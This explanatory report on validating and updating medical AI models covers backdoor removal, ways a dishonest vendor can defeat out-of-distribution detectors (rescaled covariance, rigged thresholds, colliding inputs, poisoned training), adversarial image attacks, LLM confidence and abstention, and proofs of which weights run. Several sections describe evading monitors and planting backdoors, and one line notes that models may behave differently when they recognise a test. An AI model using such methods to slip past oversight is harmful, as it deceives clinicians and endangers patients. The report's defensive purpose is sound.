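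| Answers harmful requests | 21% | 7–10% | From 58% to 43–45% |
| Negative tone | 46% | About 26% | From 58% to about 44% |

Only the first backdoor weakened faster than the model's knowledge. When the researchers removed 90% of the weights, the negative tone still appeared in 61% to 81% of answers, while the exam score fell to the level of guessing. The language model that judged the tone may have misread garbled text, but the damaged models were useless anyway. Even losing a quarter of the exam score would be too much for the hospital's chatbot.

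More precise deletion requires knowing which parts cause the behaviour, and the parts that respond to a trigger may not be the ones that cause it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other features, closer to the output, did suppress it. Similarly, when Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

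Trying to remove a backdoor also changes the weights, so the vendor's signature no longer matches and the hospital has to repeat its accuracy tests and reset its thresholds. Unless the hospital knows the trigger, it cannot check directly whether the backdoor is gone, because a model with a dormant backdoor would pass the same 10,000 tests as a model without one.

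## When the evidence comes from the model being judged

The hospital's OOD detector might catch an image with a backdoor trigger, because the image differs from ordinary X-rays. But most detectors compute their scores from the classifier's own logits or features, so whoever controls the weights also influences those scores. Even if the vendor is honest, these detectors cannot use a difference that the classifier never learned to represent.

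### What arrives with the weights

| Part of the check | Where it comes from | What a dishonest vendor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The classifier's logits or features | Train the model to give strange images ordinary features |
| Reference statistics | The vendor's training images | Change them so that every distance looks small |
| Threshold | Calibration images that the vendor chose | Set it so high that the alarm never goes off |
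| Stated confidence | Text that the model writes | Train the model to sound sure of everything |

Suppose the vendor supplies a covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score with entries 100 times too large. Every squared distance is then 100 times too small, so a hand X-ray that should score 4,000 scores 40 and is accepted because it falls below the threshold of 60. The hospital can prevent this by setting the threshold from the scores of its own ordinary X-rays. Those scores shrink by the same factor, so the images keep their ranking and the detector works as it would with the correct matrix.

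Calibration is less useful against a corrupted score, because a conformal threshold gives the right false-alarm rate even when the score is useless. The hospital can also test the detector on hand X-rays, but a vendor who expects that test can train the model to pass it.

### Colliding inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues' undetectable backdoor gives its owner pairs of different images that the model treats almost identically. Bogdanov and colleagues call two inputs *x* and *x*′ δ-colliding if the model's outputs for them satisfy

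$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \le \delta$$

They did not test OOD detectors, but the consequence for detection takes one step. Suppose a score depends on the input only through this output, so that *s*(*x*) = *g*(*M*(*x*)), and that *g* changes by at most *L* when the output moves by 1. Then

$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le L\,\delta$$

For the energy score with *T* = 1, *L* is 1. If an ordinary chest X-ray has an energy of −8.0 and its partner's logits differ by at most 0.001, the partner's energy lies between −8.001 and −7.999, however strange the partner looks. The detector therefore accepts both images or flags both, unless its threshold falls within that range.

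The bound is useful only if *L* is not too large. If *g* is merely continuous, the two scores still converge as δ shrinks, but continuity alone doesn't bound how fast. The Mahalanobis score can be very steep. If some feature has a standard deviation of 0.001 on ordinary images, a difference of 0.01 in that feature is ten standard deviations and can add 100 to the squared distance. A Mahalanobis detector might therefore still flag a near-collision.

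The argument does not apply to scores computed from layers before the collision. The hospital classifier maps 2,048 features to three logits, so at least 2,045 independent directions of change in the features leave the logits unchanged. Two images whose features differ only in those directions get the same MSP and energy scores, but a score based on distances between features can still distinguish them.

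The planted backdoor is worse because its collisions happen in the first layer. Every later layer receives almost the same numbers for both images, so scores from those layers nearly match too, except where the network strongly magnifies small differences. Scores computed from the raw pixels or from a separate network without the backdoor are unaffected.

A check to which the argument doesn't apply can still miss the attacker's pattern. Suppose the pattern randomly raises or lowers each of a million pixels by 10 brightness levels. This typically changes the average brightness by only about 0.01 levels, so a check on the average would miss it. A check that compares neighbouring pixels would probably catch it, because those pixels are usually similar in a smooth X-ray and the pattern adds 200 to their average squared difference.

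In Bogdanov and colleagues' clothing example, a simple classifier using the network's features labeled about 89% of test images correctly. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of a boot left its features much closer to those of the original picture than another boot's features were. Collisions can also happen without an attacker. In Li and colleagues' example, the features of dogs nearly matched those of cats.

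### Attacks through altered images

An attacker who has a copy of the weights can also fool a detector by altering inputs, without changing the weights. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2025), uses the term robust OOD detection for telling OOD inputs from ordinary ones even after someone has altered the inputs to deceive the detector. Common OOD scores perform very poorly on inputs altered in this way.

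In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked detectors on CIFAR-10. Their attack uses the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the score, then changes the pixels slightly so that an OOD image scores as more ordinary. It repeats this 40 times, keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. The table shows the AUROC for three limits, measured in brightness levels out of 255.

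| Detector | Limit of 2 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| PRO-GEN | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| ROSS-GEN | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

At the largest limit, MSP and energy rank the images almost exactly backwards. A change of eight brightness levels is about 3% of the full range, so a busy radiographer could easily overlook it.

The last two detectors build on GEN, a score based on how spread out the softmax probabilities are. PRO-GEN makes its own small changes to each image to lower the classifier's confidence. This helps much less against the attack in the table than when the attacker tries to make ordinary images look OOD. In that second case, its AUROC at the largest limit was 0.56.

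ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, adds random noise to 25 copies of the image and takes the median of their scores. If an image looks ordinary, ROSS also checks how closely the 25 scores agree, because scores for OOD images tend to vary more. The noise makes it harder for a carefully chosen change to the image to fool the detector, but the strongest attack still reduced ROSS-GEN's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.54 and raised its FPR95 from 46% to 88%. That attack targeted only the underlying score, so one designed against the whole ROSS procedure might do more damage. ROSS also has to run the classifier 25 times per image.

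Keeping the detector's weights secret may help more than making the detector resistant to attacks. *RODEO* (2025) describes a detector designed to resist attacks. With one CIFAR-10 class at a time as in-distribution, its average AUROC was 0.874 on unaltered images and 0.856 under a black-box attack, which does not use the detector's weights. Two stronger attacks reduced it to about 0.70. The vendor always has the classifier's weights, but a hospital that trains its own detector can keep that detector's weights private.

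### Attacks through altered training

A backdoor can target the detector without changing the classifier's diagnoses. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) assume that the attacker can alter 10% of the training data. The attacker plants two kinds of faint pattern, one to make OOD images look ordinary and one to make ordinary images look OOD.

To plant the first kind, the attacker distorts ordinary training images so heavily that they can stand in for OOD images, adds the pattern, and gives them ordinary labels. The model learns to be confident whenever the pattern is present. To plant the second kind, the attacker adds a different pattern to ordinary images and includes each image several times, once with every possible label. If the hospital's vendor trained on such data, the same X-ray would appear three times, labeled normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis.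 The classifier could do no better than assign each label a probability of 33%, which would raise the MSP score to 0.67.

| Test | AUROC without patterns | AUROC with patterns | Best AUROC after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 0.841 | 0.023 | 0.158 |
| Faces of public figures (PubFig) | 0.979 | 0.027 | 0.145 |

Like other backdoors, the attack would not show up in a normal acceptance test. Nine older backdoor attacks, designed to cause wrong labels, left the AUROC on street scenes between 0.44 and 0.60. Taghavi and Mirzaei tried seven defences, and none came close to repairing the detector.

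These AUROCs exaggerate the likely effect at a hospital, because the attacker in the experiment altered all the test images, both ordinary and OOD. Someone who could alter only a few uploads would hardly change the AUROC, but getting one unsuitable image past the detector may be enough for an attacker. An outsider would also find it hard to control 10% of the training data, though an employee who prepares the data probably would not.

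Altered training can affect how a model classifies OOD images that carry no trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) studied classifiers trained to put a particular kind of OOD image into one of their classes. Many of these models also tended to put OOD images in general into that class. A hospital could look for this by checking whether the model gives many unrelated photographs the same label. However, clean models also put considerably more OOD images into some classes than others, so such a result would only be a reason to investigate.

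### How sure a language model says it is

The hospital can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the answer is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence instead of how often they are right. This is a good reason for caution, but the percentages could still be informative, and finding out requires measurements.

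One common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and 60% to the rest, and 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are correct, the ECE is 0.05.

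In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. In one of the six question sets, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the real probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. On this set, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

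Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much newer model on less familiar material. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They later excluded 13 conjectures, some because they had already been solved. The model resolved nine of the remaining 87.

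| Questions | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| All question sets (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death within one year (Michael and colleagues) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 61.7% | 10.3% |

Models' confidence falls on harder questions, but their success rate falls more, which leaves them overconfident. Michael and colleagues found that models were underconfident on easy questions.

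The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the conjectures probably widened the gap. If a model's estimates contain random errors, keeping only the problems with high estimates favours those it overrates. Their data also show that badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking. The model's confidence separated solved from unsolved conjectures with an AUROC of 0.714, though this figure is imprecise because only nine were solved. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75% confidence, compared with 5 of the other 70.

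ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found better results on some unfamiliar questions. They asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81. Guessing among four options and always saying 25% gives 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five models did worse than guessing.

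A quarter of the questions asked for facts that no model could look up, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave a confidence of 25% and were right more often than that. They may do well here because such questions are obviously unanswerable, while an open conjecture looks like a problem the model might solve. A fungal infection that resembles tuberculosis can mislead the hospital in a similar way, because nothing in the image shows that it is unfamiliar.

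A small model's stated confidence may be unusable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights output nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hospital can compute that entropy if it has the weights, but the entropy also comes from the model under test.

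### Questions a model cannot answer

A chatbot could also decline to answer, but whether it does depends heavily on how the provider trained it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about facts beyond their knowledge. Wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, made up 98% to 99% of the failures for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. An update to the hospital's chatbot could therefore make it decline questions it can't answer far more or far less often.

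The best models have improved on a similar measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which takes the questions a model did not get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly. In November 2025, the lowest share was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 4% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. The most accurate model on that version was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% correct. Its net score, correct minus wrong answers, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right. A hospital choosing a chatbot by accuracy alone would miss this difference between the two models.

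The wording of the question matters too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time, but when asked whether the concept exists, they were wrong only 16.2% of the time. A patient who asks what an imaginary drug does is more likely to get a false answer than one who asks whether the drug is real. The hospital could have the chatbot check whether a drug exists before describing it, but the models that declined most often for invented concepts also tended to decline more often for real ones.

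Reasoning does not always help a model recognize when to abstain and then do so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, for example because a drug's dose depends on a weight that the user left out. After extra training for reasoning, two models abstained on such questions 24% less often on average. Sometimes the reasoning text expressed doubt but the final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could detect that a question was unanswerable and still answer it.

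The models in Kirichenko and colleagues' study are now old, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also judged whether each reply counted as holding back. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour with patients.

### Adding a second detector

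The hospital can depend less on the vendor by training a small detector on the raw pixels of its own X-rays. Collisions planted in the classifier do not carry over to this detector, but it has the usual problem of density and reconstruction models, which can predict or rebuild strange images easily. The detector is also less independent if the hospital starts its training from a public network that the vendor also used.

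The hospital can also check the model against a second classifier from another provider and send an image to a radiologist when the two disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Vendors may train on the same public X-ray collections, and if neither model has a label for fungal infections, both may classify such an infection as tuberculosis, making their agreement misleading.

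Suppose each of two detectors misses 20% of OOD images and the hospital acts on either alarm. If their errors are independent, they both miss an image 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they share features and miss exactly the same images, the second detector adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.04 + 0.16\,\rho$$

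so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. If the detectors tend to miss different images, ρ is negative and the result is below 4%.

Detectors with nothing in common can still have correlated misses, because some images are harder for all of them. Suppose two detectors catch every image in the easy half of the OOD images, and each misses 40% of the hard half at random. Each detector misses 20% of all the OOD images, and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% get past both, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The hospital can estimate the overlap by counting how many known OOD images both detectors miss. This count covers only the kinds of image in the test, and an attacker may look for images that fool both.

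Acting on either alarm also increases false alarms. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images, together they wrongly flag 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, the hospital would have to raise both thresholds, which would make each detector miss more out-of-distribution images.

Several weak detectors can also fail together. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that used no labelled OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached only 0.554. *MOOD* does not report whether the detectors missed the same materials, but combining detectors this weak would help little even if their errors were independent. Two independent detectors at chance, each with a 5% false alarm rate, together miss about 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flag 9.75% of ordinary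 ones, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

### Comparing answers with what happened

The strongest check on a model is the true outcome, if the hospital can find it without the model's help. Khaitan and colleagues had this advantage because a computer checked each proof in the formal language Lean. People still had to make sure that the right question had been asked. The researchers did not count two of the model's solutions, which were correct for the questions as written but exploited the accidental omission of some conditions. The researchers also used language models to compare the formal statements with the original conjectures, so their checks still depended partly on models.

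The hospital can compare the classifier's answers with laboratory tests for tuberculosis, but doctors usually order these tests for patients who already look ill or whose X-ray raised suspicion. If the classifier wrongly answers "normal", the patient may never be tested, and the mistake would then go unrecorded. The classifier's measured accuracy can look excellent because its own answers influence who gets tested.

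A random sample corrects this. Suppose the classifier marks 8,000 images a day as normal and 0.5% of them show disease. If radiologists re-read 100 of these images a day, chosen at random and without seeing the classifier's answer, they should find about 15 missed cases in 30 days. If new weights doubled the miss rate, they should find about 30, a large enough increase to notice despite chance variation. Radiologists make mistakes too, so the hospital should confirm doubtful cases with further tests.

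Outcome checks come too late for the first patients, and they work best for frequent errors. If an attacker uses a trigger to change the diagnosis on a single image to "normal", that image has a 1.25% chance of being among the 100 re-read that day.

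## Putting new weights into service

Even if version 7 of the hospital's classifier has valid signatures, loads safely and shows no sign of a trigger in scans, the hospital should not simply replace version 6 with it. The existing validity range and alarm threshold apply only to version 6's weights. The vendor's tests of version 7 are new evidence, but only for the machines and patients they covered.

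### Resetting the detector

Suppose version 6 gives ordinary X-rays an average energy of −8 and OOD images an average of −5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of −6.36 flags 5% of ordinary images and catches 91% of OOD ones. If version 7 lowers every energy by 1.5, the same threshold flags fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images but catches only 44% of OOD ones. Staff would see fewer alarms and might mistake this for an improvement. If version 7 raises every energy by 1.5 instead, the detector flags 44% of ordinary images, which staff would notice immediately.

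A new threshold would fully repair the detector in this example, because the images keep their ranking. New weights can also change the ranking, so the hospital has to check more than the threshold:

1. **Recompute the features.** The hospital runs version 7 on a reference set of ordinary X-rays and calculates new class means and a new covariance matrix. Energy and MSP do not need this step.
2. **Rebuild the calibration set.** Old calibration images can serve again if they still represent current patients and machines, but version 7 has to score them all afresh.
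3. **Set the threshold.** The conformal p-values work as before.
4. **Count false alarms on a third set of ordinary X-rays.** With 1,999 calibration images, a 5% target and 1,000 images in the third set, the hospital should expect about 50 alarms. Anything from about 33 to 67 is compatible with chance.
5. **Run the detector on a fixed collection of OOD images.** A useless score can pass step 4, so the hospital also needs to know whether version 7's detector still catches hands and children's chests.

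None of these images should come from the vendor's training data, but some might if the hospital has shared X-rays with the vendor. Balachandran found that thresholds set on training data raise too many false alarms.

The order of the steps also matters, because parts of the detector may need refitting before the threshold is set. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector for adversarial images on photographs with changes such as noise and pixelation. New thresholds brought the false-alarm rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target, but the paper warns that larger changes to the model may require refitting first.

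Other hospital software may also use the score, for example to sort a radiologist's work list. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) keeps such software working by translating each version's raw scores to a fixed scale, where 0.5 means a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.7 means 0.01% and 0.85 means 0.001%. Values in between follow the logarithm of the rate, so a raw score that 0.03% of ordinary inputs exceed becomes about 0.60. The method suits services with a lot of traffic, because a rate of 0.001% is one input in 100,000, which a hospital cannot estimate from 2,000 X-rays.

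### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The hospital next runs both versions on the same 1,000 X-rays with known answers.

| | Version 7 right | Version 7 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6 right | 870 | 30 |
| Version 6 wrong | 50 | 50 |

Suppose new weights raise a model's accuracy on 1,000 test cases from 90% to 92%. The new model corrects 50 of the old model's errors but gets 30 cases wrong that the old model got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the 50 corrections positive flips and the 30 new errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which here is 30 of 900, or 3.3%.

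McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the improvement. It ignores the 920 cases in which both versions are right or both are wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the other 80 cases would be equally likely to favour either version. With *b* gains and *c* losses, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-30)^2}{50+30} = 5.0$$

Equally accurate versions would produce a value this large about 2.5% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.025). An exact binomial (coin-toss) calculation gives about 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. Testing both versions on the same X-rays makes the gain much easier to detect. If the hospital had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 X-rays and found the same accuracies, *p* would be about 0.12.

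The test treats all errors alike. Version 7 might correctly label 50 healthy chests that version 6 had labelled pneumonia, but mislabel as normal 30 tuberculosis cases that version 6 had labelled correctly, and the statistic would still be 5.0. It also doesn't take into account which 30 patients were affected. If 25 of them had their X-rays on the same bedside machine, the hospital should not use version 7 for that machine. A change from one wrong label to another does not affect the statistic, even if a tuberculosis case goes from "pneumonia", which a doctor would follow up, to "normal". And 1,000 images are too few to reveal much about rare diseases or triggers.

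Someone therefore has to look at the 30 X-rays. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* notes that confident answers can flip too, so these may not be borderline cases. It adds that flips are most likely when the new model has more classes, for example if the vendor added a label for fungal infections. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), developers can limit negative flips by penalising the new model during training when it departs from the old one, or by keeping the old model and choosing between the two models' answers for each input. The hospital can't retrain the classifier, but it can set a maximum flip rate in its contract.

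### Silent running and gradual release

In a silent run, version 7 processes every new X-ray but the screen shows only version 6's answer. This tests the new weights on images from current patients and machines without affecting care. It also saves labelling work, because when both versions give the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so radiologists can count gains and losses by reading only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 900 of 10,000 images a day, reading a random 100 of these each day for ten days yields 1,000 disagreements, far more than the test set contained. The hospital still needs to re-read a random sample of images to find the errors that both versions share.

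Disagreement can be useful even without an old version to compare against. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, which trains a model with a range of plausible final layers instead of one. D3M measures how often these layers' answers differ from the model's main answer, first on held-out ordinary data and then in use. An unusually high rate in use is a warning. The vendor would have to build this into the classifier, and each new set of weights would need its own calibration.

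A silent run cannot show how radiologists respond to the new answers. The hospital can find this out by showing version 7's answers for 5% of patients, about 500 images a day. It should choose the patients at random, because a single department's patients may differ from the rest. It should also write down its reasons for stopping before the release, when nobody has yet seen results they would like to explain away. For example, it might stop if:

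- the detector flags more than 40 of the 500 images in a day, when about 25 would be normal
- radiologists find 17 or more missed cases of disease in five days
- version 7 calls one obvious case of tuberculosis normal

The second limit assumes that radiologists re-read all of the roughly 400 images that version 7 marks as normal each day. If 0.5% of those images show disease, as with version 6, the radiologists should find about 10 missed cases in five days. Chance alone would produce 17 or more about 3% of the time. If version 7 misses twice as many, the hospital has a 78% chance of reaching the limit. Checking the total every day for months would cause many more false alarms, so a long release needs one of the sequential tests for streams.

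### Returning to the last good version

If the hospital stops the release of version 7, it has to restore everything that belonged to version 6, including the configuration, reference statistics and alarm threshold. Version 6 with version 7's threshold would be another untested combination. The hospital should keep version 6's files as one signed package and practise restoring them before it releases version 7.

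A planned return is compatible with the rule against old versions if, as with TUF's snapshots, the rule applies to the number of the approval instead of the age of the weights:

| Approval number | Approved weights |
|---|---|
| 41 | Version 6 |
| 42 | Version 7 |
| 43 | Version 6 again |

After approval 42, the update program rejects approval 41 but accepts approval 43, although both name the same weights. The hospital can require two people to sign any approval that returns to earlier weights. If it learns of a serious flaw in version 6, it should also stop accepting that version as a fallback. If version 7 then fails, the safe response is to have radiologists read the images without a classifier.

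### Which weights are actually running

The hospital can have the loading program on its own server check the file's hash at every start. It can't do this for a chatbot that runs on the provider's computers. *NanoZK* (2026) warns that a provider can substitute a cheaper model, quantize the weights without telling anyone, or return stored answers.

One solution is hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a measurement of the software it started. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which Intel's processor signs a hash-like measurement of the virtual machine and NVIDIA's graphics processor signs a report on its own state. The hospital checks both signatures against the manufacturers' keys and compares the measurements with the expected values. The hardware also encrypts the data and weights so that the company operating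 the computer cannot read them.

The measurement covers the software loaded at launch. Weights usually load later, so the hospital learns which weights were loaded only if the measured software hashes the weight file, refuses to load any other file and includes the hash in its report. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these environments are not secure by design against someone who can physically tamper with the machine, so the hospital must also trust whoever guards the data centre.

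The other solution is a cryptographic proof of the computation. As *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains, the provider first publishes a commitment Com(*W*), which fixes the weights *W* without revealing them. For each input *x*, it returns the answer *y* and a proof π. The hospital's program runs

$$\text{Verify}(A,\, x,\, y,\, \text{Com}(W),\, \pi)$$

and accepts if weights matching the commitment produce *y* from *x* with the architecture *A*. This does not show that the weights are any good. The attack in the paper's title uses weights that take trivially little computation, and a proof about a backdoored model is just as valid. The hospital therefore needs to link the commitment to the version it tested, for example by requiring proofs for the answers in its acceptance test.

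*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, which produces full proofs, and a faster protocol that the paper introduces. In the faster protocol, the provider commits to the network's internal values and reveals only those along a path through the network. The table also includes the overhead of attestation, taken from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

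| Evidence | Reported cost | What the hospital relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, near zero for 70 billion | The chip makers and the data centre |
| Full proof (zkLLM) | 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B, 2.4 seconds to check it | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Lightweight proof | About 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check, and 3.4 MB of data | Measurable differences between the internal values of different models |

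Full proofs are still far too slow for conversation because a language model runs once per token. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds of proving per run for Llama-2-13B, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026), a design for commercial services, reduces the work by proving only a sample of the matrix multiplications and skipping weights that an answer did not use.

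The hospital could also ask for proofs of only some answers. If a provider uses the wrong weights for 5% of requests, 60 randomly chosen proofs have a 95% chance of exposing it. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove. Such spot checks would probably miss a provider that changes only one patient's answer.

Attestation is the more practical choice for most hospitals today. Proofs make sense for occasional audits, or when a hospital has reason to distrust the data centre's operator.

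### What regulators require of updates

The US rules for updates focus on whether the regulator authorised a change in advance, the UN rules on whether a vehicle maker controls its update process, and the EU rules on whether a change creates a new system.

In the United States, a manufacturer can describe future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow the underlying law.

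Under the December 2024 issue of FDA's guidance, the manufacturer should set test acceptance criteria in advance and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update may lose half a point of accuracy, six updates can lose three points without any of them failing against its predecessor. The plan should state that the manufacturer will record any test failure it cannot resolve and will not release the change. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

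UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers the approval of vehicles with regard to software updates. According to a presentation by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, give the software an identification number that can be read from the vehicle, and inform users about each update. For updates sent over a network, the vehicle must also have enough power to finish and a way to restore the software if the update fails.

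According to the testing company UL, this restore function deals with failed or interrupted installations. It would not be triggered by new weights that install correctly but recognise pedestrians less well, so a manufacturer needs its own criteria for going back to the old ones. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026) announced that amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 for all parties that apply it. Some details of the identification numbers are still under discussion, according to a working document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

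Under the EU AI Act, some changes turn a high-risk system into a new one that needs another conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists changes that may affect compliance and changes of intended purpose. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. This exception resembles the FDA's plan, but it describes systems that adapt automatically, so its application to a vendor that retrains a classifier and sends new weights every few months is less clear.

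The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification is vague, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines. Vendors have some time, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

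A classifier on the market before the August 2028 date must meet these requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether new weights with the same architecture count as such a change. If the classifier is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change.
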